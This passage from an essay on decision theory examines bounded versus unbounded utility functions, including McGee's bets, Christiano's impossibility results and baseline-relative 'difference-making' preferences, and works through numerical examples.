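If v is unbounded, a linear utility function is unbounded too, and an exponential one is bounded in only one direction. For example, u = 1 − 2^(−v/10) stays below 1 but has no lower limit. It gives outcomes worth 20, 10 and 0 utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so a sure 10 is as good as a 2/3 chance of 20. Adding 990 units of distant value to every outcome shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor, 2^99, so the break-even chance remains 2/3. With u = v/(v + 10), the same addition lowers the break-even chance from 0.75 to about 0.505.

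But this function has no lower bound. Starting from zero, a loss of 100 lowers utility by 1,023, and a loss of 1,000 lowers it by about 10³⁰, so a mugger's threats sway someone with this function far more than someone who goes by expected value. A person with this function is also so cautious that, at every level of wealth, they refuse a coin toss that would cost them 10 on tails, however much they would gain on heads.

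Reversing the curve would give utility a lower bound but remove its upper bound. So if v can rise and fall without limit, a utility function that is bounded above and below must make some choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

### Subtracting first

The LessWrong reader wanted to bound utility without having to study ancient Egypt before making a decision. They had read about Colyvan's proposal, described in the first section, to take differences in utility state by state. They hoped that subtraction would remove whatever nobody can change, so that the bound would apply only to what is at stake in the choice.

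They also suspected that bounding differences could lead someone to trade in a circle. Suppose a person refuses to pay a dollar for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but would pay a penny for the same chance of a hundredth of the prize. If they ignore the tickets they already hold each time they consider another, they will keep buying penny tickets until they have a hundred. They will then sell all of them for a dollar, since they value the chance at the full prize at less than that, and end up where they started.

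For example, suppose a single draw pays out with a chance of 1/10, each ticket costs 1 and adds 20 to the prize, and differences are capped at 20. Buying one more ticket gains 19 if the draw pays out and loses 1 if it does not, so it scores 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1, however many tickets the person already holds. But buying ten tickets rather than none gains 190, which counts as 20, if the draw pays out and loses 10 if it does not, so it scores 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.

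| Number of tickets | Score against one ticket fewer | Score against no tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | −7 |

Three options are enough for a cycle. One ticket beats none by 1, three tickets beat one by 0.2, and no tickets beat three by 0.7. The suspicion about selling is also correct. Someone who has paid 10 for ten tickets would accept a refund of 3, because a 0.9 chance of getting back 3 outweighs a 0.1 chance of losing a prize that counts as 20.

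Bounding totals at 20 avoids the cycle. If a person starts at 0, one ticket raises the average to 1. A second would take the prize past the limit and reduce the average to 0.2, so the person refuses it. But the number of tickets they buy depends on where they start. At −10 they buy two, and at 20 they buy none. The capped rule gives the same scores from any starting point, as the questioner wanted, but it produces the cycle.

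### Colyvan's relative expectation

Several people replied that the questioner had misread Colyvan. His rule, relative expectation, subtracts the utilities of outcomes, and if a person's utility function is bounded, those utilities are already bounded. The bounding comes first, then the subtraction, then the averaging.

Bounding utility before taking differences avoids cycles, but choices can still depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. A bounded utility function gives every gamble a finite average, so relative expectation ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does. Relative expectation can change a verdict only in cases like the Petrograd game, which require an unbounded function.

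In one reply, the person offered the penny tickets is assumed to have an ordinary utility function. If a single ticket at the full price is a bad deal, then at least one of the penny tickets must be a bad deal too, because a hundred good deals in a row could not add up to a bad one. The person therefore stops buying before they reach a hundred. This argument relies on additivity, which depends on bounding utilities before subtracting them.

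The questioner then saw that they had mistakenly been subtracting unbounded values and bounding the result, which is the difference rule. They were disappointed to learn that Colyvan's rule could not help with Egypt, and wondered whether it might be better to leave utility unbounded and look for another way to stop the mugger.

### Bets against unbounded utility

Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility and goes back to unbounded utility must accept recklessness, which Beckstead and Thomas show causes trouble even without expected utility. A reckless person thinks that any chance of winning, however small, is better than a sure finite prize if the finite amount to be won is large enough. The same chance of an infinite prize must then also be better than the sure prize. A reckless person therefore prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize for certain.

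The philosopher Vann McGee constructed a series of bets that harms anyone with unbounded utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats his proof as a compelling but incomplete case for a bound. In the following version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The amounts are in units of utility, and each bet is off if neither of its two results occurs.

| Bet | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
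| First | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 6 if it first comes on toss 2 |
| Second | 7 if it first comes on toss 2 | 22 if it first comes on toss 3 |
| Third | 23 if it first comes on toss 3 | 62 if it first comes on toss 4 |

The series continues, and every bet has an expected utility of 1. For example, the second gives a 1/8 chance of gaining 22 and a 1/4 chance of losing 7. But someone who takes all the bets loses exactly 1, no matter which toss first lands heads. If heads first comes on toss 3, they gain 22 from the second bet and lose 23 on the third. A person with bounded utility is safe because the stakes soon exceed any gain or loss that their utility function allows.

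The trap needs infinitely many bets. Someone who takes only the first three bets gains 3 on average, and gains 62 if heads first comes on toss 4. McGee admits that nobody will face an infinite series of bets, but says it would be surprising if being rational depended on that. A comment under the essay compares his argument to adding up the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …. Grouped as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + …, the series seems to rise to infinity, and grouped as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + …, it seems to fall to minus infinity. Mathematicians conclude from this that the series has no sum, not that there must be a largest number.

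### Christiano's impossibility results

The researcher Paul Christiano needs only a single gamble, not an infinite series of decisions. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that no preferences over all possible gambles satisfy three conditions:

- **Antisymmetry:** A and B are never each better than the other.
- **Unbounded utilities:** There is an endless series of ever better outcomes, and an even chance of the next outcome, otherwise a fixed poor one, is better than having the current outcome for certain. The poor outcome is itself worse than an even chance of the first outcome in the series, otherwise the poor one.
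- **Dominance:** If we replace every possible result of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble becomes better, even if it has infinitely many possible results.

The conditions do not mention a utility function, completeness or transitivity. To see why they conflict, consider prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on in a coin game. After winning, the player can exchange the prize for another coin toss:

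| Heads first comes on | Probability | Prize | Exchange for an even chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27 |

Each exchange is an improvement, so by dominance the game with exchanges is better than the original. But the exchanges don't change the probability of any prize. For example, the player now wins 3 if heads first came on toss 2 and the exchange succeeded, which has a probability of 1/8, as before. The probability of 0 is still 1/2, because every exchange leads to 0 half the time. The game is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

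Christiano notes that the proof also works with less risky exchanges, where each step reduces the chance of winning only slightly, as in the devil's trades. Someone who caps differences accepts trades like those, even though they do not accept that the stakes grow without limit. They avoid the contradiction by treating the two versions of the game as different gambles, because the prizes occur in different states.

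If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a much weaker form of dominance is enough. It requires only that a gamble is better than a fixed outcome if all its parts are, and worse if all its parts are worse. Suppose the prizes alternate between gains and losses: 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on. If we group tosses 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on, the expected loss in each pair is larger than the expected gain, so the game is worse than nothing. If we take toss 1 alone, then group 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and so on, every part has a positive average, so the game is better than nothing.

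Christiano considers several ways to avoid the contradiction. Treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable violates dominance, and it means not caring about an extra dollar in every state. Ignoring small probabilities also violates dominance, because mixing gambles can push the probabilities of some results below the threshold. Using infinite numbers like Skala's does not remove the contradiction. Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to accept that utility is bounded. For someone with unbounded preferences, he suggests giving up probabilities as a description of uncertainty, although he later became somewhat more willing to give up dominance instead.

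### Paying not to know

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs developed an argument that also works against a person who makes only two decisions. In St Jules's version, someone holds a gamble with infinite expected utility, though every possible result is finite. A genie offers to tell them the result and will pester them until they listen or pay him 50 dollars to leave.

Once the person knows the result, the genie offers to replace it with a new gamble that has the same chances as the old one, for a fee of 100 dollars. Any result is finite, so the new gamble is better even after the fee. The person can foresee that they will accept, so if they listen, they are certain to end up with a new gamble and 100 dollars less. Paying the genie to leave costs only 50 dollars, so they pay to avoid learning the result.

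They could plan to listen and refuse the exchange, but they would then have to act against their preferences when the offer came. Someone with cyclic preferences who foresees a trader's offers faces the same choice. A person with bounded utility avoids this problem because they would rather keep a good enough result than exchange it.

Commenters raised two doubts about how much this shows. One was that someone could exploit the weakness only if they could offer a gamble with infinite expected utility. The other was that such gambles cause trouble for so many theories that it may be better to restrict the principles of decision theory to simpler cases than to reject unbounded utility.

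### Keeping unbounded utility

The most common reply to Christiano was that unbounded utility is harmless if very large outcomes are unlikely enough. This resembles Fishburn's 1975 solution, which excludes games like Menger's from the theory.

It is harder to defend as a claim about what we should believe. One comment under Christiano's post argues that if a hypothesis's probability depends on the length of the program that describes it, as in Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor, probabilities cannot fall fast enough as the stakes rise. A short program can describe a St. Petersburg game for any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate, so the game's probability is not negligible. To avoid this, a person would have to consider hypotheses less likely just because more is at stake.

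There is some reason to lower the probability of a hypothesis on which one person's choice will decide the fate of 3^^^3 others, since very few people could be in such a position. But Christiano replies that a universe could also contain 3^^^3 people who all make ordinary choices. Nobody in it has special power, so this reason for lowering the probability does not apply, even though the total value is just as large.

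Other commenters would allow only gambles with finitely many possible results. Christiano doubts that much of the idea of unbounded utility would remain under this restriction. He argues that if a person might face infinitely many different decisions during their life, their parents' decisions about how to raise them already had infinitely many possible results.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, responds to Beckstead and Thomas by arguing that people can sometimes ignore formal decision theory without being irrational, as they did for most of history. This is a good answer to Pascal's mugger, but it is less useful to people who want the theory for decisions with very large stakes. Christiano says he gave up unbounded utility because he could not get sensible answers to questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological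 progress.

Unbounded utility does not completely remove the dependence on Egypt either. The distant past does not affect comparisons of expected value when all the expectations are finite, but Russell proved in a 2023 paper that this independence cannot extend to every gamble. He assumes that sufficiently large improvements far away can always make up for losses nearby, and vice versa. Under this assumption, if gambles like the St. Petersburg game are possible, any ranking that respects stochastic dominance must sometimes depend on distant things that our choices leave unchanged.

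## Since 2022: comparing every option with one baseline

A limit on differences produces cycles because each pair of options is compared separately. Measuring every option against the same baseline, usually doing nothing, prevents this. If B is the baseline, option A's score is the average of f(v(A) − v(B)) over the states. Each option has a single score, so ranking them from highest to lowest is transitive. People who give to charity often reason roughly this way when they ask how much difference a donation would make. Since 2022, philosophers have debated whether this is a good way to help others, because an option can score well against doing nothing and still be worse for the world.

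### One score for each option

The formal theory of baselines comes from economics. Sugden's *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (2003) gives axioms for preferences that depend on a reference act, which may be uncertain. *Third-generation prospect theory* (Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, 2008) explains that someone who satisfies these axioms scores each outcome against the reference act's outcome in the same state, then averages the scores.

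In their example, a person owns ticket 1 in a 100-ticket raffle with a single £100 prize. Swapping it for ticket 2 gives a 1% chance of being £100 better off and a 1% chance of being £100 worse off. Someone who gives losses more weight than gains will refuse to swap, although the tickets are equally good. Bar-Hillel and Neter found in 1996 that people usually refuse such swaps even when offered a small payment. If f(−d) = −f(d), the gain and the loss cancel out, so any payment makes the swap worthwhile.

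If the baseline has the same value b in every state, each option's score is the average of f(v − b), which is its expected utility with the bounded utility function u(v) = f(v − b). For example, suppose the baseline is doing nothing, which gives 0 in every state, and the cap is 10. The earlier gambles X (20, 0, 0), Y (10, 4, 4) and Z (0, 8, 8) then have summed scores of 10, 18 and 16, the same as if we had bounded totals at 10.

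The baseline also removes the dependence on ancient Egypt, because value that every option shares raises b by as much as it raises each option. This is consistent with the earlier proof that only linear and exponential utility functions ignore a fixed background. That proof assumed a single utility function, but a person with a baseline uses a different one whenever b changes.

An uncertain baseline has a different b in each state, so each state has its own utility function. Schmidt and colleagues' version of the theory always respects stochastic dominance if the baseline is certain. If the baseline is uncertain, their version guarantees only that one option ranks above another if it is better in some states and worse in none. The baseline is usually uncertain for anyone who wants to improve the world, since nobody knows how the world will go if they do nothing.

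### When the baseline moves

X, Y and Z formed a cycle because X beats Y by 2, Y beats Z by 2, and Z beats X by 6. If one of them is the baseline, the scores are:

| Baseline | X | Y | Z | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −2 | 6 | Z |
| Y | 2 | 0 | −2 | X |
| Z | −6 | 2 | 0 | Y |

Each row is a transitive ranking, but it reverses the direct comparison between the two options other than the baseline. With X as the baseline, Z ranks above Y because Z beats X and X beats Y, yet Y beats Z in a direct comparison. The same reversal happens in every cycle of three options.

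The table also shows that a person whose baseline is whatever they have now never settles on an option. If they start with X, they switch to Z, then to Y, and then back to X. The money pump needed a trader to offer the options in the right order, but this person goes around the cycle even when they can choose from all three every time, paying any fee for each switch. Someone who keeps X as the baseline switches to Z once and stays there.

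Baselines can move quickly in practice. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) describes an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar. When he offered to exchange the gifts a few minutes later, people tended to prefer the one they already had. The baseline can also be unclear. If someone buys a newspaper every morning, the status quo as they approach the newsstand could be buying one as usual or not having one yet.

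Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1991 theory of such preferences requires transitivity for each reference point but allows cycles of exchange when the reference point moves. Munro and Sugden add a condition that rules these cycles out. They also point out that someone who cares only about changes from what they currently have will repeat the same trade until they have nothing left to give up. The buyer of penny tickets had this problem. The buyer stops at one ticket if the baseline is always owning no tickets, but buys another the next day if the first ticket becomes part of the status quo overnight.

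A restricted form of Sugden's 2003 theory excludes cycles under some further assumptions. One way to exclude them is to cap gains but count losses in full. Since f(d) is then never greater than d, any exchange with a positive score raises expected value, and a series of such exchanges can't lead back to its starting point. In the example, a person with X keeps it, because the possible loss of 20 outweighs the two gains of 8. But with no limit on losses, Pascal's mugger could succeed by threatening harm instead of promising a reward.

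A baseline can also serve as a minimum standard. Bossert and Suzumura's *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (2007) studies a rule that only requires a person to choose something at least as good as a reference option. If X is the status quo, the rule allows X or Z but not Y. The rule does not prevent the cycle if each choice becomes the new status quo, because each switch from X to Z to Y to X meets the standard.

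### Making a difference

In a paper circulated in 2022 and published in 2024, Greaves and colleagues examine the use of baselines in doing good. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers A to B exactly when A is better. Someone with difference-making preferences instead prefers whichever option lets them make the better difference themselves.

The difference someone makes should not depend on how directly they are involved. In a talk on the paper, Greaves and colleagues give the example of an animal lover who could either work in a shelter or take a job at a bank and donate enough to hire three shelter workers. The bank job helps more animals. The paper therefore measures the difference a person makes by how much better the outcome is than if they had done nothing. Greaves and colleagues write in a footnote that measuring the difference between each pair of options instead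 would make the comparisons cyclical when combined with risk aversion.

Even without risk, preferring to make a larger difference can lead to odd wishes. Suppose Jon can help after a landslide in a neighboring town. If the landslide is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. If he always prefers to make a larger difference, he will hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and colleagues do not consider this objection decisive, because Jon cannot affect how severe the landslide is. If he could, the extra deaths would count as part of the difference he makes.

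The more serious problems arise when people are averse to risk in the difference they make. Mustafa has $1,000 to give and believes that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If the two chances are independent, splitting the money reduces the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%. Suppose $1,000 does 20 units of good at a charity that works, and $500 does 10. If his utility equals the good he does, up to a cap of 10, giving everything to one charity has an expected utility of 5 and splitting the money has 7.5, although both do 10 units of good on average. The case for splitting depends on measuring Mustafa's own contribution, since his $1,000 hardly affects the uncertainty about the total amount of good in the world.

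### Acting when doing nothing is better

Suppose three states are equally likely and differences count only up to 10:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Acting | 9 | 19 | −1 |
| Capped difference | 9 | 9 | −10 |

The capped differences add up to 8, so acting ranks above doing nothing. But doing nothing stochastically dominates acting, because it gives an equal chance of 0, 10 and 20, while acting gives an equal chance of −1, 9 and 19. The earlier example of dominance compared two gambles directly, and the same fault occurs when one of them is a permanent baseline.

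In a coin-toss example from Greaves and colleagues, doing nothing gives a total of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, for a total of 10 or 20 + x. For any positive x, B is better for the world, because both options have an even chance of a total of 10 and B's other possible total is higher. Someone whose utility is the square root of the difference they make still prefers A whenever x is less than 20. A cap makes the problem worse, because if utility equals the difference made up to a cap of 10, A has an expected utility of 10 and B has 5, however large x is.

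Greaves and colleagues argue that a benevolent person must choose B because, as in the earlier example of dominance, the states do not matter in themselves. Their argument is convincing as a claim about benevolence, but it does not rule out other reasons to care about one's own contribution.

### Two people who both play safe

The paper's other main objection is that people who act separately can do less good together if each caps the value of the difference they make. Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. Safe saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Suppose the harm from Safe is equivalent to losing 0.2 of a life, and each person counts the difference they make as worth at most 3 lives. Safe then scores 1.8 and Risky scores 1.5, whatever the other person does. Both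 therefore choose Safe and together do the equivalent of saving 3.6 lives, although they would certainly have saved 4 if both had chosen Risky.

Well-meaning people can also fail because they can't communicate or because they have different beliefs. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of failure, in which people agree on the probabilities, but every stable combination of choices is worse for the world than some other combination, whatever happens. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change only their own choice. This failure is impossible if everyone maximizes the expected value of the same utility function, because the combination with the highest expected utility is always stable.

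People who share a bounded utility function therefore avoid the problem, but people with different ones may not. In another of the paper's examples, two people rank all certain outcomes the same way, but only one is averse to risk, and they end up with a combination that is worse in every state. Rio and Renzo, by contrast, have identical preferences and still end up with a worse result. They could avoid it by considering the difference they make together, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two rather than everyone.

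One person can also do worse by judging decisions separately. Suppose someone with a cap of 10 faces two decisions:

- In the first, they choose a certain gain of 9, which scores 9, over an even chance of gaining 20, which scores 5.
- In the second, they choose an even chance of losing 20, which scores −5, over a certain loss of 9, which scores −9.

Together, these choices give an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11. The two rejected options would have given an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 9.

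*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that if people divide their sources of income into groups and evaluate each group separately, their preferences respect dominance only if all the sources are in one group, although larger groups make violations easier to avoid. The result concerns income, but it suggests that someone who caps differences should at least apply the cap to all their decisions together. Even then, the cap would leave out everything they do not control, which is why doing nothing could dominate acting even in a single decision.

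### Reasons to care about one's own difference

In 2024 the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck explored two defenses of being averse to making no difference. One treats the aversion as a practical strategy. People usually know much more about what a donation will add than about how much value the world contains, so they might do more good by concentrating on what they know. Similarly, parents may do more good by looking after their own children than if everyone tried to look after all children equally.

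Such a strategy is safe only if it rarely selects dominated options. In the coin example, B dominates A only if doing nothing is better on heads than on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + x. If x is 1, the range is narrow, so violations may seem rare.

They are much more common if people are very uncertain about the rest of the world, as Christian Tarsney's work suggests. Suppose one option adds 10 for certain, and another has an even chance of adding 30 or nothing. The cap gives the first a score of 10 and the second a score of 5. Suppose also that the background value is independent of both options and could be almost anything. For any level of total value, the certain 10 raises the total to that level if the background is less than 10 short of it. The gamble does so half of the time if the background is less than 30 short. If each range of 10 is less likely than the two ranges below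 it combined, the gamble is more likely to reach any given level, so it dominates the certain 10 even though it is independent of the background.

Someone could reject stochastic dominance because it would make them take too many long shots. They could still hold that one option is better than another if it is better in some states and worse in none. This position is consistent, but they can no longer defend the cap on utility as a strategy for making the world as good as possible.

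Clatterbuck's other defense is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people want their own lives to be meaningful, but find it odd to seek meaning through benevolence by being less benevolent. Clatterbuck answers that people also care about the difference others make. They might object if a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that have a 1% chance of being sentient, because the money would almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people also think it matters morally whether someone caused a good result or only made it more likely.

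She also suggests that improvement may be valuable in itself, since a life that begins badly and ends well can seem better than one with the same total happiness in the opposite order. This supports caring about change over time, which is distinct from the difference a person makes. Someone who prevents a disaster makes a large difference even if nothing improves.

### Changing how we compare with the baseline

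St Jules is sympathetic to difference-making but objects to standard risk-averse versions because they give doing nothing an unjustified advantage. Suppose an action is as likely to lead to a tornado as doing nothing is, but in different states of the world. If losses count more than gains, the tornado the action might cause outweighs the one it might prevent. Almost any action could have such effects, so these versions could recommend doing nothing most of the time. If the baseline is a person's current plan, these versions also discourage changing it.

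An S-shaped f removes this bias because equal gains and losses cancel out. With such an f, a dominated action can still score above doing nothing, as in the example where acting scored 8, and a dominating action can score below it. If doing nothing gives 0, 10 and 20 in the three states and acting gives 21, 1 and 11, acting dominates, but its capped differences add up to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8.

St Jules's second proposal is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the original example, we then compare −1, 9 and 19 for acting with 0, 10 and 20 for doing nothing. Acting is worse by 1 at each position, so doing nothing is preferred. Sorting guarantees that no option beats one that dominates it, but it makes choices depend on uncertain value that nobody can affect.

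X and Z are an example. Their sorted outcomes are (0, 0, 20) and (0, 8, 8), so X wins by 10 − 8 = 2. Now suppose a distant galaxy adds 0, 100 or 200 units in the three states, whichever option the person chooses. The outcomes become (20, 100, 200) and (0, 108, 208), which are already in order, and Z wins by 6. With this background, all three direct comparisons among X, Y and Z are the same as they were without sorting, so the cycle remains. The person could ignore the galaxy before sorting, but St Jules notes that they would then no longer respect dominance for total outcomes.

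His third proposal is to stop treating inaction as special. The baseline could be a random choice among all the options, or every option could serve as the baseline in turn, with the scores added up as in a tournament. For X, Y and Z, the tournament totals are:

- X: 2 − 6 = −4
- Y: 2 − 2 = 0
- Z: 6 − 2 = 4

Z wins, and a random baseline gives the same order. But if we remove X, Y beats Z, so the comparison between Y and Z depends on a third option. St Jules accepts this if there is a good enough explanation. It seems reasonable that the expected result of choosing at random depends on the options, but he admits it is unclear why anyone should compare their options with a random choice.

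The result also depends on how we count options. Suppose a person can choose Y by pressing a button with either hand, quickly or slowly, and we count these as four options. X's total is now 4 × 2 − 6 = 2, each version of Y scores 0, and Z's total is 6 − 4 × 2 = −2. X wins, although only the number of ways to press the button has changed. St Jules suggests counting options in whatever way seems most natural, which may be somewhat arbitrary.

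### The best alternative as the baseline

Robert (2023), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, gives each option its own baseline, which is the utility of the best alternative to it in each state. He subtracts this baseline from the option's utility and averages the differences across states, without capping them. Regret theory with large menus instead compares each option with the best one available, which may be the option itself. Because Robert excludes the option itself, the best option in a state scores the amount by which it beats the second best.

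With two options, the theory agrees with expected utility. With more, an option gets extra credit for being far ahead in some state. Robert's example is a walk with an even chance of sun or rain:

| Option | Utility in sun | Utility in rain | Expected utility | Average lead over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho and boots | 2 | 10 | 6 | −3 |
| Umbrella and boots | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
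| Umbrella and running shoes | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Boots only | 8 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Running shoes only | 10 | 2 | 6 | −3 |

The umbrella and boots have the highest expected utility. Robert's theory instead recommends the poncho and boots or the running shoes alone, each of which is best in one kind of weather. If the only options are the poncho with boots and the umbrella with boots, the theory recommends the umbrella with boots.

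Robert argues that how worthy an option is of being chosen depends on how it compares with the best alternative, because the person would otherwise choose that alternative. This is plausible when outcomes are certain, and the option with the highest utility still ranks first. The reason for averaging these comparisons is less clear when the best alternative differs from state to state, because someone who doesn't know the weather can't choose the poncho if it rains and the running shoes if it's sunny.

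Adding an option that is worse in every state can also change the choice, which violates Quiggin's condition for regret theory. Robert accepts that people could exploit this by inventing options, but replies that we can follow Bradley Monton and ignore outcomes with negligible probabilities, so an invented option's very unlikely outcomes don't count.

This reply fails when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose two states are equally likely, A gives 10 and 0, and B gives 0 and 9. A wins, with an average lead of 0.5. Now add C, which gives 9 and −1, so it is worse than A in both states. A's lead in the first state falls from 10 to 1 because C is now the next-best option there, and A's average becomes (1 − 9)/2 = −4. B's average is still (−10 + 9)/2 = −0.5, so B wins.
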